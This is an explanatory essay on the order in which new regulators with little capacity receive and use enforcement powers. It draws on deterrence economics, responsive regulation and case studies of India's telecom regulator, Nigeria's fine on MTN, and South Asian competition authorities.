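# Sequencing the enforcement powers of new regulators with thin technical capacity

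## Enforcement powers, capacity and credibility

A regulator is a public body that makes companies follow a particular set of rules. A telecom authority supervises phone and internet networks, a competition authority acts against cartels, abuse of market power and harmful mergers, and a data protection authority enforces the law on the use of personal data. Many countries in Africa and South Asia have founded such bodies since the 1990s, often under laws modeled on those of richer states, and these laws tend to grant the full set of powers from the start. A new authority may have the legal power to search offices, fine a multinational and ban a product while it has a few dozen employees and no lawyer who has argued such a case.

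Formal powers are what the law allows a regulator to do, and capacity is the staff, money, technical skill and legal strength it has to use them. While capacity lags behind powers, someone has to decide what comes first. Sequencing is the order in which a regulator receives its powers or chooses to use them. Legislators set part of that order by bringing sections of a law into force on different dates, and the regulator decides the rest case by case.

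The order of enforcement powers matters because companies adjust to what they see a regulator do. A regulator's credibility is their expectation that it will detect a breach, act on it and ensure its decision is carried out. Announcing a large fine does not guarantee credibility. In February 2025 Nigeria's data protection authority fined Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, $32.8 million. allAfrica's *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026) reports that the authority set the fine aside in a settlement within nine months. The authority disputes this, and maintains in BusinessDay's *Meta penalty slashed as Nigeria opts for reform over revenue* (2026) that it reduced the sum and that the government received part of it. Credibility also depends on leverage, meaning what a company stands to lose in the country if it defies the regulator. A phone company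 with a licence and thousands of masts has a lot to lose, whereas a website without a local office may have only its users there.

Governments have begun to give equally new bodies powers over advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose models and the systems built on them). They face the same choice about where to start.

### From guidance to prosecution

Most regulatory laws contain a similar range of powers, from mild to severe. The details differ by country, but what a regulator needs to use each power is fairly constant.

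| Power | What the regulator does | Staff and skill | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Publishes its reading of the law | A few people who know the law and the industry | None about any particular company |
| Registration | Makes companies enter their details on a register, often for a fee | Clerks and a working database | Proof that the duty covers the company; the missing entry shows the breach |
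| Demand for information | Orders a company to hand over documents or answer questions | Someone who knows what to ask for and can read the reply | A lawful reason for asking; to punish silence, proof of delivery and a missed deadline |
| Inspection | Sends officers into premises or computer systems | Trained officers, a travel budget and, in technical fields, engineers | A legal ground, and in many countries a warrant for forced entry |
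| Enforcement notice | Orders a company to correct a breach by a deadline, with a penalty if it ignores the order | Investigators, and a lawyer who can draft an order precise enough to obey | Proof of the breach, and a record that the company had a chance to answer |
| Fine | Demands money | Accountants or economists to justify the sum, and litigators for the appeal | Proof of the breach, of its gravity and of the turnover or gain behind the sum |
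| Prohibition | Stops a product or a practice altogether | Lawyers ready for an urgent hearing, and someone able to check that the company has stopped | Proof strong enough to justify immediate damage to a business |
| Prosecution | Takes a company or its managers to a criminal court | Criminal lawyers, and the cooperation of police and prosecutors | Proof to the criminal standard, often including intent |

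The resources a regulator needs to impose a sanction depend at least as much on which breach it pursues as on how severe the sanction is. To fine a company for ignoring a demand for documents, an authority needs only the letter, proof of delivery and a missed deadline. To fine the same company because its advertising system processes personal data unlawfully, it may need engineers, months of correspondence and an expert whose evidence can withstand cross-examination.

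Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies*, distinguishes tasks that weak states can manage from tasks that they mostly cannot. Their factory inspectors may be able to check that a dangerous machine has a guard, but less able to judge a company's written plan for running its own safety system. Their tax officials can tax land, which cannot be moved, but pursuing the profits that multinationals shift between countries takes highly educated staff. Braithwaite reports that Australia could recover about a billion dollars in avoided tax for every million it spent on this work. A regulator that avoids every hard case therefore also gives up the most important ones.

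The powers also depend on one another. A regulator that cannot obtain documents or enter premises will rarely have the proof it needs for an enforcement notice or a substantive fine. A prohibition, by contrast, can be easy to issue but nearly impossible to enforce, because the regulator has to notice if the company resumes the banned activity, and the company needs a reason to comply.

### What an announced fine is worth

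A company that faces a regulator has to guess what a breach will cost it. The economics of deterrence gives a way of writing the guess down. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people break the law when they expect to do better by it than by spending their time and money elsewhere. If *Y* is the income from an offence, *f* the punishment, *p* the probability of conviction and *U* the value that the offender puts on money, then the expected value of the offence is

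*EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)*

A risk-neutral offender treats a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 as a certain loss of 10, so the punishment has the same effect as subtracting *p × f* from the offender's income.

In the case of a young regulator, *p* bundles together several things that can go wrong separately. It helps to split them:

*E = p × s × c × F*

Here *E* is the expected penalty and *F* is the announced fine, meaning the amount the regulator imposes. The term *p* is the chance that the regulator finds the breach and reaches a decision, *s* is the chance that the decision survives in court, and *c* is the share of the fine that the state then collects. The collected fine is the amount the company pays after appeals and settlements.

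In a hypothetical example, one authority announces a fine of 100 million, but it decides only one breach in ten (*p* = 0.1), wins three appeals in ten (*s* = 0.3) and collects half of what it wins (*c* = 0.5). The expected penalty is 1.5 million. Another authority fines only 5 million, but it decides half of all breaches, wins nine appeals in ten and collects 90 per cent. Its expected penalty is about 2 million. Although the first authority's fine is twenty times as large, a company deciding whether to comply faces an expected penalty about a quarter lower.

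Because the four terms multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the expected penalty, but some cost far more to double than others. Doubling *F* takes only a decision by the regulator or an amendment by the legislature. Doubling *p* requires more investigators, and doubling *s* requires better investigators and lawyers. England and other countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and many poor and Communist states in Becker's own day, paired a low chance of conviction with very harsh punishment. Becker suggested that they did so because catching people uses public money. A government can cut the police budget and keep the expected punishment the same by raising the penalty in proportion. A data protection law with a very large maximum fine and an office of thirty people seems to make the same trade-off.

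The bargain fails if the other terms fall as the fine rises. Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict if punishments are very high. Companies also have more reason to contest a larger fine, since 5 million may not be worth a year of litigation and 100 million certainly is. If doubling the fine halves the chance that it survives, the regulator has gained nothing. In the invented example, the fine is twenty times larger, but the product of the other three terms is 27 times smaller. Some fieldwork supports this worry. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), which draws on studies of mining, pharmaceutical and nursing-home regulators, argues that a mostly punitive strategy wastes money on litigation, with a very punitive mining inspectorate spending more time in court than in mines, and teaches an industry to make legal counterattack part of its culture.

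Becker shows that certainty deters better than severity if offenders like risk. If they dislike risk, raising the punishment by a given percentage deters them more than raising the probability of punishment by the same percentage. Nobody can tell a multinational's attitude to risk from its balance sheet, which is a good reason to assume risk neutrality and treat the results as rough.

The formula also leaves out several things that can matter more than the fine, most obviously the gain from the breach. If unlawful processing earns a company 10 million, neither authority in the example deters it, and the difference between 1.5 and 2 million has no effect. A corrective order that makes the company delete data or change a product takes away the gain itself, and may cost the company more than any fine would have. Delay also reduces the real cost of a fine. At an interest rate of 20 per cent,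 a fine that the company pays after five years of appeals costs it about 40 per cent of the announced sum.

Firms may also comply to protect their reputation. Ayres and Braithwaite describe interviews with executives of large corporations that had gone through publicity crises over alleged wrongdoing. Few of the companies had suffered serious damage to profits, and few executives had feared it, but the executives cared deeply about their own and their company's reputation. If that is typical, a published finding has some force even when the fine is small. A finding by a little-known foreign authority may not carry the same weight at a multinational's headquarters.

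### Three views on sequencing

Suppose an authority in its second year, with forty employees, receives a well-founded complaint against the country's largest foreign platform. One school of thought is that it should write to the company, explain the law and hold back penalties. Another is that it should find a case it can win, against this company or one nearly as well known, and impose a widely publicized fine. A third is that it should not judge such complaints yet, and should enforce only a handful of precise rules until it and the courts have matured.

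The case for gradual escalation comes mainly from Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation*. Scholars and officials had long argued over whether companies obey because they fear punishment or because someone persuades them. The book's first answer comes from the political scientist John Scholz, who modelled enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single encounter, the company does best by cheating and the regulator by punishing, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Over many encounters, the regulator often does better with tit-for-tat, which means cooperating until the company cheats, retaliating at once, and forgiving as soon as the company complies again.

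Braithwaite's interviews and observations also led him to this policy. He found managers who took costly steps to comply even where the legal risk was close to zero. One pharmaceutical company, for example, kept fairly high standards in a poor country with no effective drug regulation. Such managers resent being treated as crooks, but companies that weigh the cost of complying against the legal risk will exploit a regulator that only persuades.

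In the enforcement pyramid, the regulator starts at the wide base by explaining the breach and asking the company for a plan to repair it. If that fails, it moves up to warnings and then to growing penalties. At the narrow top it incapacitates the company, for instance by taking away its licence. Braithwaite matches each level to a different kind of company: dialogue for those that mean well, penalties for those that calculate whether to comply, and incapacitation for those that will not or cannot comply, such as a nuclear operator whose managers lack the engineering knowledge to run the plant safely. Even in grave cases, the regulator starts at the base unless it has compelling reasons not to, and it moves back down when the company reforms.

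Thin capacity is one of the best arguments for an enforcement pyramid. No government can enforce all its laws, and an authority that spreads its effort evenly gives every company the same tiny probability of enforcement. Braithwaite points to tax audits that backfire because they teach hardened cheats how much they can get away with. A pyramid concentrates the expensive work on the few companies that refuse to comply. Companies that expect the regulator to keep escalating have a reason to settle early, and they then bear much of the cost by compensating victims and paying for new compliance systems.

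Escalating enforcement needs a credible final sanction, and Braithwaite concedes that "big sticks are expensive" and that poor states have the fewest. He suggests that an authority bring in more partners at each step, such as professional bodies, campaign groups or foreign regulators, instead of escalating its own penalties. A civil aviation authority might call on the US Federal Aviation Administration against an airline that flouts safety standards. He also recommends paying insiders to bring cases. Under the US False Claims Act, a whistleblower whose case the Justice Department takes over and wins receives 15 to 25 per cent of the money, and such suits had recovered more than $12 billion by 2003. But the scheme depends on working courts and a strong Justice Department, so its success in the United States is only modest evidence that it would work elsewhere.

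Research on state-building also warns against giving young organisations tasks that are too complex and too burdensome, too soon and too often. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, call this premature load bearing. It usually follows isomorphic mimicry, in which a state copies the outward form of a successful institution elsewhere, such as its laws and organisation chart. The resemblance hides the fact that the copy does not work. Overload undercuts learning on the job and drains political support, and *Capability Traps*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, argues that it can make an organisation's existing abilities weaken or collapse. More training may not help if the load stays the same. The sensible remedy is to cut the task down to what the organisation can do, but this tends not to appeal to professionals who want the modern version.

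Pritchett and colleagues' argument against placing premature demands on states supports starting small, but it applies only loosely to fines on multinationals because it concerns states as a whole, with examples such as schools. It is also easy to call a demand premature after an institution has collapsed. The argument would be much weaker if authorities that took on large companies in their first years came out stronger and better funded. The enforcement pyramid, in which regulators begin with persuasion and escalate to penalties, is also open to challenge. Early persuasion would be wasted time if companies ignored letters and guidance for years and acted only after the first penalty, and regulators that never moved beyond persuasion would simply be lenient.

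Those who favour an early, visible sanction start from the same formula but point out that companies have to estimate *p*, *s* and *c*, with almost no evidence when the authority is new. One completed case can therefore change the estimates of every company in the market at once, deterring many of them with very little enforcement work.

How much an early case changes companies' view of a new authority depends on how the case ends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies think there is a 20 per cent chance that the authority is capable. In its first two years, a capable authority has a 50 per cent chance of imposing and collecting a fine, a 20 per cent chance of announcing one that collapses, and a 30 per cent chance of doing nothing. For an incapable authority, the chances are 5, 60 and 35 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, a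 collected fine raises companies' estimate that the authority is capable from 20 to about 71 per cent. A collapsed fine lowers it to about 8 per cent, and two years of doing nothing lowers it to about 18 per cent.

On these numbers, an early sanction is very useful if it holds, but far more damaging than inaction if it does not. The advice therefore makes sense only with a rule for choosing the case. The obvious candidates are breaches that are simple to prove, by companies over which the regulator has leverage. A large multinational is often the most tempting choice but the worst on both counts. Tracy Keshi of the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development in Nigeria told Premium Times, in an investigation republished by allAfrica, that the Meta settlement could set a precedent for large technology companies to negotiate around penalties. Companies should learn from an early sanction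 that they cannot do this.

A fine that collapses is one kind of evidence against this view. Another would be a fine that survived and that the company paid, but that changed nobody's conduct. Braithwaite's work suggests a further drawback, since companies are more likely to accept a penalty as fair, and to comply afterwards, when dialogue came before it. A quick fine on a company that has already ignored a written warning would satisfy both schools. They disagree about whether a regulator should look for such a case in its first year, and about how long it should keep talking.

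The third position starts from the fear that private companies will not invest in networks if a government could later force down prices or change the terms. Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, examined when companies will invest despite this risk by comparing telecom regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that many kinds of regulatory procedure can produce satisfactory results as long as something restrains officials from acting arbitrarily. Without that restraint, companies do not make long-term investments. In some countries, the only way to restrain officials may be an inflexible regime whose rules leave them little to decide.

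Here, a credible regulator is one that will not overreach, whereas for the other two schools it is one that will act. Narrow rules can support both kinds of credibility. A rule that requires every operator to file its interruption figures by 31 March is easy to check and hard to dispute, so it raises *p* and *s* together without new staff. It also leaves officials little discretion to exchange for bribes. Braithwaite admits that his own approach is worrying in corrupt societies because it gives officials more discretion, which they can use to demand larger bribes. *The Institutions of Regulation*, a later paper that builds on Levy and Spiller, distinguishes regulatory policy, such as whether prices are close to costs, from regulatory governance, meaning whether the rules and processes behind the policy are established and stable. On this view, a young authority should get its governance right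 first, even if its policy is crude for some years.

Telecom networks suit rigid rules unusually well because investors sink their money for decades, and prices and coverage are easy to measure. Where products change every few months, a precise rule can be out of date before anyone enforces it. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a cat-and-mouse game in which companies comply with the letter of a rule and the state writes ever more specific ones to close the gaps, though they blame punitive enforcement for starting it. If authorities had used broad discretion in weak institutional settings, and courts had upheld their decisions and companies had obeyed them, that record would also count heavily against waiting to grant it. Levy and Spiller themselves found that a regulator can build credibility in unpromising surroundings, and their five countries are too few to show how long "until institutions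 mature" is likely to be.

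## Telecom regulators in India and Nigeria

Levy and Spiller drew their warning about arbitrary officials from the telecom industry. The cases of two other telecom regulators show that much also depends on how a regulator's powers are worded and who controls the companies' licences. The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) lost its most ambitious cases because judges found that the law did not support its actions. The Nigerian Communications Commission fined the phone company MTN more than a year's revenue and collected about a third of the fine. No court decided whether the commission had the power to impose it.

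### India: a regulator that could only advise on licences

The Delhi High Court, in *Union Of India vs Telecom Regulatory* (1998), traced TRAI's origins to the National Telecom Policy of 1994. The Department of Telecommunications both ran and regulated phone services, and the government wanted to separate the two jobs as private companies entered the market. It created TRAI by ordinance in January 1996 and issued a second ordinance in March because the bill had not come up in Parliament. A permanent law followed in 1997.

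TRAI had broad powers over operators. It could issue binding directions, and its job was to make networks connect to each other, regulate how operators shared revenue, monitor quality and settle disputes between operators. But it could only recommend when to license a new operator, on what terms, and when to revoke a licence. The government kept the power to grant and revoke licences under the Indian Telegraph Act of 1885, which Parliament left unchanged. The government therefore licensed every company that TRAI supervised, while also setting telecom policy and running much of the network itself.

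The conflict came when the government amended the licence of Mahanagar Telephone Nigam Limited (MTNL), the state-owned phone company in Delhi and Mumbai, to let it offer mobile service. Private mobile operators complained to TRAI that the government had not waited for its recommendation. TRAI, then less than two years old, agreed. It interpreted the word "recommend" broadly, held that the government, which licensed the whole industry, could not grant or amend a licence without TRAI's recommendation, and declared the amendment illegal.

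On 16 July 1998 Justice Usha Mehra overturned the decision. TRAI could give service providers binding directions, and the private operators had relied on the Act's definition of a service provider, which "means the Government and includes a licensee". Mehra found that a parliamentary committee had proposed the definition to cover government departments that run phone services, and that the government as licensor fell outside it. She held that a recommendation is advice and leaves the decision to someone else. If licensing required TRAI's advice, she reasoned, TRAI could stop all licensing by withholding it. TRAI also lacked a High Court's power to declare a government act invalid. It kept its authority over the government's own phone services.

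Because of the ruling, the private operators lost more than the MTNL case. Macroscan, an Indian economics website, reported in January 2000 that several of them had persuaded TRAI to suspend penalties the department had imposed for breaches of licence conditions. Those cases then failed because TRAI had no jurisdiction over disputes between the licensor and its licensees.

In September 1999 TRAI then ordered that mobile customers would no longer pay for incoming calls. A fixed-line caller would pay 3.60 rupees a minute to reach a mobile phone, and mobile operators would receive 0.80 rupees per local call. A campaign group, Telecom Watchdog, sued on behalf of fixed-line users, and the government's phone operators joined the case. In January 2000 two High Court judges struck down the order, along with a regulation of May 1999 that let TRAI override licence agreements when it set the terms for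 connecting networks. The 1997 Act listed regulating how operators shared revenue among TRAI's functions, but the judges held that TRAI had no power to fix the shares. TRAI was now close to being a mere tariff-setting authority, as counsel for the private operators had warned in 1998.

The government announced a reform at once. Its ordinance of January 2000 and the Act that followed moved dispute settlement from TRAI to a new body, the Telecom Disputes Settlement and Appellate Tribunal (TDSAT). As the Supreme Court of India explained in *Cellular Operators Association of India v. Telecom Regulatory Authority of India* (2016), TDSAT hears disputes between the licensor and a licensee, between operators, and between an operator and a group of consumers, as well as appeals against TRAI's decisions. Civil courts may not hear these matters. The reform repaired most of the damage from 1998 because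 private operators could again challenge the government's licensing decisions before a specialist body, which now had clear legal power to hear them. The amended Act also addressed the January 2000 ruling on interconnection by letting TRAI fix interconnection terms "notwithstanding" anything in older licences.

The government gave up little power in the reform. It remained the licensor, and it could still bind TRAI with directions on policy and decide what counted as policy. Under the Government of India's *Telecom Regulatory Authority (Amendment) Ordinance 2000*, the government sets how long TRAI's chairperson and members serve, up to three years.

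TRAI's early rulings were only partly a mistake. They exposed gaps in the law within three years, while a more cautious regulator might have lived with an unclear mandate for much longer. But TRAI took on the strongest possible opponent where its own legal basis was weakest, and that opponent then wrote the changes to the law.

The new tribunal, TDSAT, did not defer to TRAI either. In 2005 it upheld two appeals against TRAI's port charges (fees for plugging into another operator's exchange), according to a later judgment on Indian Kanoon, a database of Indian case law. But in a case between TRAI and the state operator BSNL, the Supreme Court called TRAI's power to make regulations "wide and pervasive" and held that only Parliament could annul or modify those regulations. Courts could still review whether a regulation was consistent with the Act and the constitution, and TRAI lost on those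 grounds in 2016.

### The call-drop rule

Since 2009 TRAI had required operators to drop no more than 2 per cent of calls on average over a month. Consumers kept complaining, and on 16 October 2015 TRAI added a compensation rule. From 1 January 2016, an operator had to credit the caller one rupee for every call that dropped within its network, up to three a day, and notify the caller within four hours. The Attorney General, who defended the rule, put the cost to the industry at about 2.8 billion rupees a year, or 0.3 per cent of revenue.

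The Delhi High Court upheld the rule in February 2016, but the Supreme Court of India struck it down in May. The most damaging evidence was a technical paper that TRAI itself had published four weeks after issuing the rule. The paper attributed 36.9 per cent of dropped calls to the consumer, but the rule made operators pay for those calls too. The government's lawyers offered to apply it only where the operator was at fault, but the judges replied that this would mean rewriting it. Almost all the operators in court also met the 2 per cent standard, so TRAI would have penalized them for service that its other regulation allowed.

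TRAI had consulted the industry and consumers and held an open meeting within six weeks. But the judges found that it had given no reasoned answer to the operators' objection that many drops were beyond their control. They also could not find out how TRAI had chosen compensation of one rupee per dropped call and a limit of three calls a day, or why the person called got nothing. A caller might lose four or five paise (hundredths of a rupee) on a call that dropped after a few seconds and receive a rupee in compensation.

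The reform of 2000 weakened TRAI's case in two ways. Its new preamble required the regulator to protect operators as well as consumers, and the court held that a rule penalizing compliant operators defeated that purpose. The reform also took away TRAI's power to judge disputes. India's electricity commissions can hear a case, establish fault and award compensation for the loss. TRAI had tried to get the same result with a general rule, and the court objected that this imposed a penalty without proof of fault or loss.

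The case had little to do with a shortage of staff or technical skill, because TRAI's own analysis contained the figure that led the court to strike down the rule. If TRAI had finished the analysis before issuing the rule and limited the rule to network faults, it would have removed the court's main objection, though perhaps not all of its objections.

TRAI's ordinary penalties were small. In 2016 the Act allowed a fine of up to 100,000 rupees (about $1,500 at the time) for violating a TRAI direction, 200,000 for a repeat offence, and up to 200,000 more for each day the violation continued. TRAI also had its own scale of "financial disincentives" for missed quality standards, which it raised the day before it issued the call-drop rule. The new maximum was 200,000 rupees per standard for an operator that kept failing, and the amount did not depend on how many customers were affected. These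 sums were negligible for an industry with annual revenue of nearly a trillion rupees, which helps explain why TRAI adopted a rule that made operators pay for each dropped call.

### Nigeria: 200,000 naira per line

Under Nigeria's 2011 subscriber registration rules, an operator owed 200,000 naira, about $1,000 in 2015, for each SIM card that was active without a valid registration. The government regarded such cards as a security problem because kidnappers and the militant group Boko Haram used them. The Nigerian Communications Commission was no longer a new regulator by 2011, having licensed MTN Nigeria, a subsidiary of the South African MTN Group, in February 2001.

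The Nigerian Communications Commission (NCC) escalated its enforcement in steps in 2015, much as Ayres and Braithwaite would advise. ITWeb Africa's *NCC suspends all regulatory services for MTN Nigeria* (2015) cites a commission document according to which operators had received lists of invalid registrations up to four weeks before the deadline. In Engineering News' *Nigerian commission stands by MTN fine, the company's 2nd*, the commission's spokesman, Tony Ojobo, said that it met all the operators on 4 August and gave them seven days to cut off the lines. He said it audited the networks on 14 August, then fined MTN 102.2 million naira, Globacom 7.4 million, Etisalat 7 million and Airtel 3.8 million. Each fine divides evenly by 200,000 naira, giving 511 lines for MTN and 37, 35 and 19 for the others, which suggests that the commission charged for lines it found still active in the audit.

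According to Ojobo, the other three complied and MTN did not. On 20 October the commission fined MTN again, for all the lines it had disconnected late. Most accounts, including MTN's, put the number at 5.1 million, which would make the fine 1.02 trillion naira. The official fine was 1.04 trillion, which corresponds to 5.2 million lines, the figure in The East African's *Nigeria slaps $5.2b fine on MTN* (2015). The fine was about ten thousand times as large as the one a few weeks earlier, and nearly five times MTN Nigeria's profit for 2014.

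The sum then fell in stages:

| Date | Step | Billion naira | Billion dollars at the time | Share of the original, in naira |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2015 | Fine | 1,040 | 5.2 | 100% |
| 2 December 2015 | Commission's letter reducing the fine | 674 | 3.4 | 65% |
| 3 December 2015 | Letter correcting the day before's | 780 | 3.9 | 75% |
| 10 June 2016 | Settlement | 330 | 1.67 (official rate) or 0.90 (parallel market) | 32% |
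| February 2016 to May 2019 | Seven payments | 330 | about 1.1 | 32% |

The commission's December letters reflected poorly on it. MTN's *Further update on the fine imposed by the Nigerian Communications Commission* (2015) reports that the letter of 2 December announced a 35 per cent cut and the next letter a 25 per cent cut. The commission called the lower fine in the first letter a typo, according to TechCentral, a South African technology news site, but the error would have had to affect both the percentage and the sum. Neither letter explained how the commission had worked out the reduction.

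MTN had to pay the fine by 31 December but went to court instead. According to Nigeria CommunicationsWeek, its lawyers argued that the commission could not write a regulation, set the penalty and then impose a fine payable to itself, and that MTN had not had a fair hearing before a court. Techpoint Africa reported that MTN dropped the suit in February 2016 at the request of the Nigerian authorities and paid 50 billion naira as a gesture of good faith.

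Under the settlement of 10 June, set out in MTN's *Update to Noteholders on Nigerian Fine and Withdrawal of Cautionary Announcement* (2016), the company owed 330 billion naira in all, with the balance of 280 billion due in six instalments over three years. MTN also promised to follow the industry's governance code, comply with its licence, and list its Nigerian subsidiary on the local stock exchange. The subsidiary's shares began trading on 16 May 2019. MTN kept to the payment schedule, and ITPulse's *MTN makes N55Bn final payment for SIM Card infraction* (2019) reported the last instalment on 31 May. MTN Nigeria's *Consolidated and separate financial statements for the year ended 31 December 2019* (2020) confirm the full sum.

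In naira, the collected fine was 31.7 per cent of the announced fine, or 42 per cent of the corrected figure of 780 billion. In dollars MTN paid a smaller share, because the naira lost value over the three years. The 50 billion naira paid in February 2016 was worth about $250 million at the official rate. MTN Nigeria's *Listing by Introduction* (2019) gives revenue per customer for 2018 in both currencies, which implies about 338 naira to the dollar. At that rate, the other 280 billion comes to about $830 million, for a total of roughly $1.1 billion, or 21 per cent of the original $5.2 billion. This is probably a slight underestimate, since the naira was somewhat stronger when MTN made its July 2016 and March 2017 payments.

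### Why MTN paid

In terms of the expected-penalty formula, the commission collected about a third of a $5.2 billion fine, and nobody measured its chance of winning in court. Even a fifth of that fine is far more than most regulators in poorer countries could hope to get from a multinational.

The Nigerian commission's main source of leverage was the licence. According to the document that ITWeb Africa cites, the commission suspended all regulatory services to MTN until it paid. A phone company needs its regulator's approval for much of its ordinary business. In 2019, for example, MTN Nigeria needed approval to take over the spectrum of a smaller company it had bought, and the 50 per cent rise in phone tariffs in January 2025 also went through the commission. By withholding approvals, a regulator can keep pressure on a company without going to court or hiring anyone. *MTN Nigeria settles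 fine* (Tredger, 2016) reports that in May 2016 MTN's chief operating officer spoke of the colossal damage from the fine and the withdrawal of services. TRAI had no comparable leverage, since it could only advise the government to revoke a licence.

MTN also had too much in Nigeria to leave. It had about 60 million customers there, more than in any other country, and Fox News (2015) described the subsidiary as by far the group's most lucrative, with $1.8 billion invested. After the fine, MTN's shares fell 12 per cent in a day, their worst fall since 1998, and within two weeks the group's chief executive had resigned. The shares rose 18 per cent on the day of the settlement, according to The News' *MTN to pay N330b to Nigeria as final ‘fine’ settlement* (2016), but were still 22 per cent below their level before the fine. Share price movements this large give directors a reason to settle quickly,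 even on terms their lawyers might have improved.

The breach was also easy to prove, because a SIM card either had a valid registration by 11 August or did not, and the commission had already sent the operators its lists. Ojobo said that MTN admitted the breach and asked for leniency in a letter of 2 November. MTN could then dispute only the commission's powers and the size of the fine.

A later dispute suggests that leverage alone would not have been enough to make MTN pay. In 2018 Nigeria's Attorney General demanded 242 billion naira and $1.3 billion from the company, about $2 billion in all, for allegedly unpaid public revenue. MTN had the same customers and masts to lose as in 2015, but this time it denied owing the money, sued, and pursued the case until the Attorney General withdrew the demand in January 2020 and passed the matter to the tax and customs services. The comparison is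 imperfect because the Attorney General does not control phone licences. Still, the state got 330 billion naira in the earlier case for a breach it could count, while the larger 2018 demand rested on contested accounts.

MTN's legal argument might well have succeeded. Templars' *Nigeria's Judiciary Restricts Imposition* (2023), a law firm's note, describes a case in which Nigeria's oil spill agency fined ExxonMobil 10 million naira. The Court of Appeal held that the agency had acted as a judge by imposing the fine, which the constitution did not allow. A court might have treated the telecom commission differently, because its regulation fixed the penalty per line in advance. But the risk of losing gave the commission a good reason to accept less than it had asked for.

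### The case that bargaining weakened the commission

Critics can point to several signs that the fine was more a matter between governments than an act of regulation. ISS Today's *Can diplomacy save MTN in Nigeria?* (November 2015) treated it as a test of President Muhammadu Buhari's new government and of its relations with South Africa. DW's *Nigerian executive steps down over fine* (2015) quoted the head of the South Africa-Nigeria Chamber of Commerce on how much revenue the fine would bring the government. MTN dropped its suit at the authorities' request and announced that it had settled with the Federal Government. Its promise to list on the stock exchange was unrelated to SIM cards.

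The reductions may also have taught companies that fines in Nigeria are negotiable. Francis Osuyah, a board member of the same chamber of commerce, told reporters in December 2015 that MTN had won its reduction by talking to the commission. The commission never explained its figures, so other companies could not tell whether MTN had earned the reduction by admitting the breach or by its size and connections. The government's later demands also suggest that a settlement was not final. Besides the Attorney General's claim, the central bank pursued MTN in 2018 over some $8 billion, as Central Banking's *Nigerian central bank in $8 billion court battle with telecoms company* reported. A company that settles with one government body would want some assurance that others will not make new demands.

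Some of this criticism is overdone. The commission's own head signed the settlement, and the money went into the commission's account at the central bank, according to The Eagle Online (2016). The original sum was also hard to defend as a measure of the harm. At 2018 prices, 200,000 naira was about eleven years' revenue from an average MTN customer. A flat charge per line makes a fine easy to calculate, but without a cap the total can grow too large for any regulator to insist on, so some retreat was almost inevitable. The commission's main failure was that it reduced the fine without publishing its method.

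There is less evidence that the giant fine changed MTN's conduct than that it raised money. MTN disconnected the 5.1 million customers in August and September 2015, after the ultimatum and around the time of the first, small fine. The trillion-naira penalty came weeks later and punished the delay. It may have deterred later breaches by MTN or its rivals, but it cannot have caused the disconnections. An ultimatum and fines of at most 7.4 million naira were enough to make the other three operators comply.

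Bargaining also left the commission's powers untested in court. Other plaintiffs sued in June 2017 to have MTN's licence revoked, but the judge dismissed the case because they had missed a three-month deadline, according to National Daily's *Court dismisses suit seeking revocation of MTN's licence*. A company with no licence to lose would have less reason to settle, and could still ask a Nigerian court MTN's question about who may impose a fine.

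## Competition authorities in India and Pakistan

Competition authorities do not issue licences, so they lack the leverage that brought MTN to a settlement in Nigeria. A cement maker can challenge a fine in court and keep selling cement. Companies in India and Pakistan have done this with most of the fines, measured by value, and many have disputed, as MTN did, whether a body outside the judiciary may both find a company guilty and punish it.

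The Competition Commission of India, founded in 2003, could do little except train staff and promote the new law until 2009, and it began to review mergers only in 2011. The Competition Commission of Pakistan, by contrast, could impose large fines, search offices and demand documents from its founding in 2007.

### India's years without enforcement

India's Competition Act of 2002 replaced a 1969 law against monopolies. The government brought most of the Act into force during 2003 and appointed a chairman and one other member to the new Competition Commission. A lawyer, Brahm Dutt, challenged the appointment rules in the Supreme Court, arguing that the Commission would decide legal disputes as a court does and so should be led by a judge chosen by the Chief Justice. The government replied that an expert regulator did not need a judge in charge. On 31 October 2003, seventeen days after the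 Commission was founded, the court suspended the Commission's judicial functions, according to extracts from a later judgment in TaxTMI (2019).

Justice Balasubramanyan (2005) closed *Brahm Dutt vs Union Of India* without settling the question because the government promised to amend the Act. He suggested that the government consider two bodies, one to regulate and one to adjudicate. Parliament's 2007 amendment created an appeal tribunal headed by a senior judge and made the Chief Justice or a nominee chair of the selection committee, but the Commission still both investigated companies and judged them.

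The chairman did not take up the post while the case was pending, and the other member, Vinod Dhall, ran the Commission with a skeleton staff for nearly five years. Dhall retired in early 2008, and Business Standard reported that the Commission then had no members for several months. A new Commission of seven members began to act against cartels and abuse of dominance in May 2009. The Commission began reviewing mergers on 1 June 2011, according to an interview published by Manupatra, an Indian legal database.

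This roughly resembles the gradual start that the enforcement pyramid recommends, but nobody planned it. Companies that ignored the Commission's advice before 2009 risked nothing, because the Commission had no penalties to escalate to.

The Commission also came out of this period with little capacity. Bhattacharjea (2010), in *India's New Antitrust Regime*, found that almost all the staff trained in 2003 and 2004 had left before enforcement began, some for other government departments and some for law firms. Their successors were mostly on loan from other departments, and most posts were empty. The Commission and the tribunal also inherited more than 2,000 pending cases from the body that had enforced the 1969 law, many of them consumer complaints about late delivery or faulty goods. Eighteen months into enforcement, the Commission's website listed 25 orders, of which 14 closed inherited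 inquiries and 11 dismissed new complaints without an investigation.

### Pakistan's full set of powers

Pakistan's Commission used its powers early. In 2009 it fined about twenty cement makers more than six billion rupees after searching the office of their trade association. The companies went to court, as did many that the Commission fined later.

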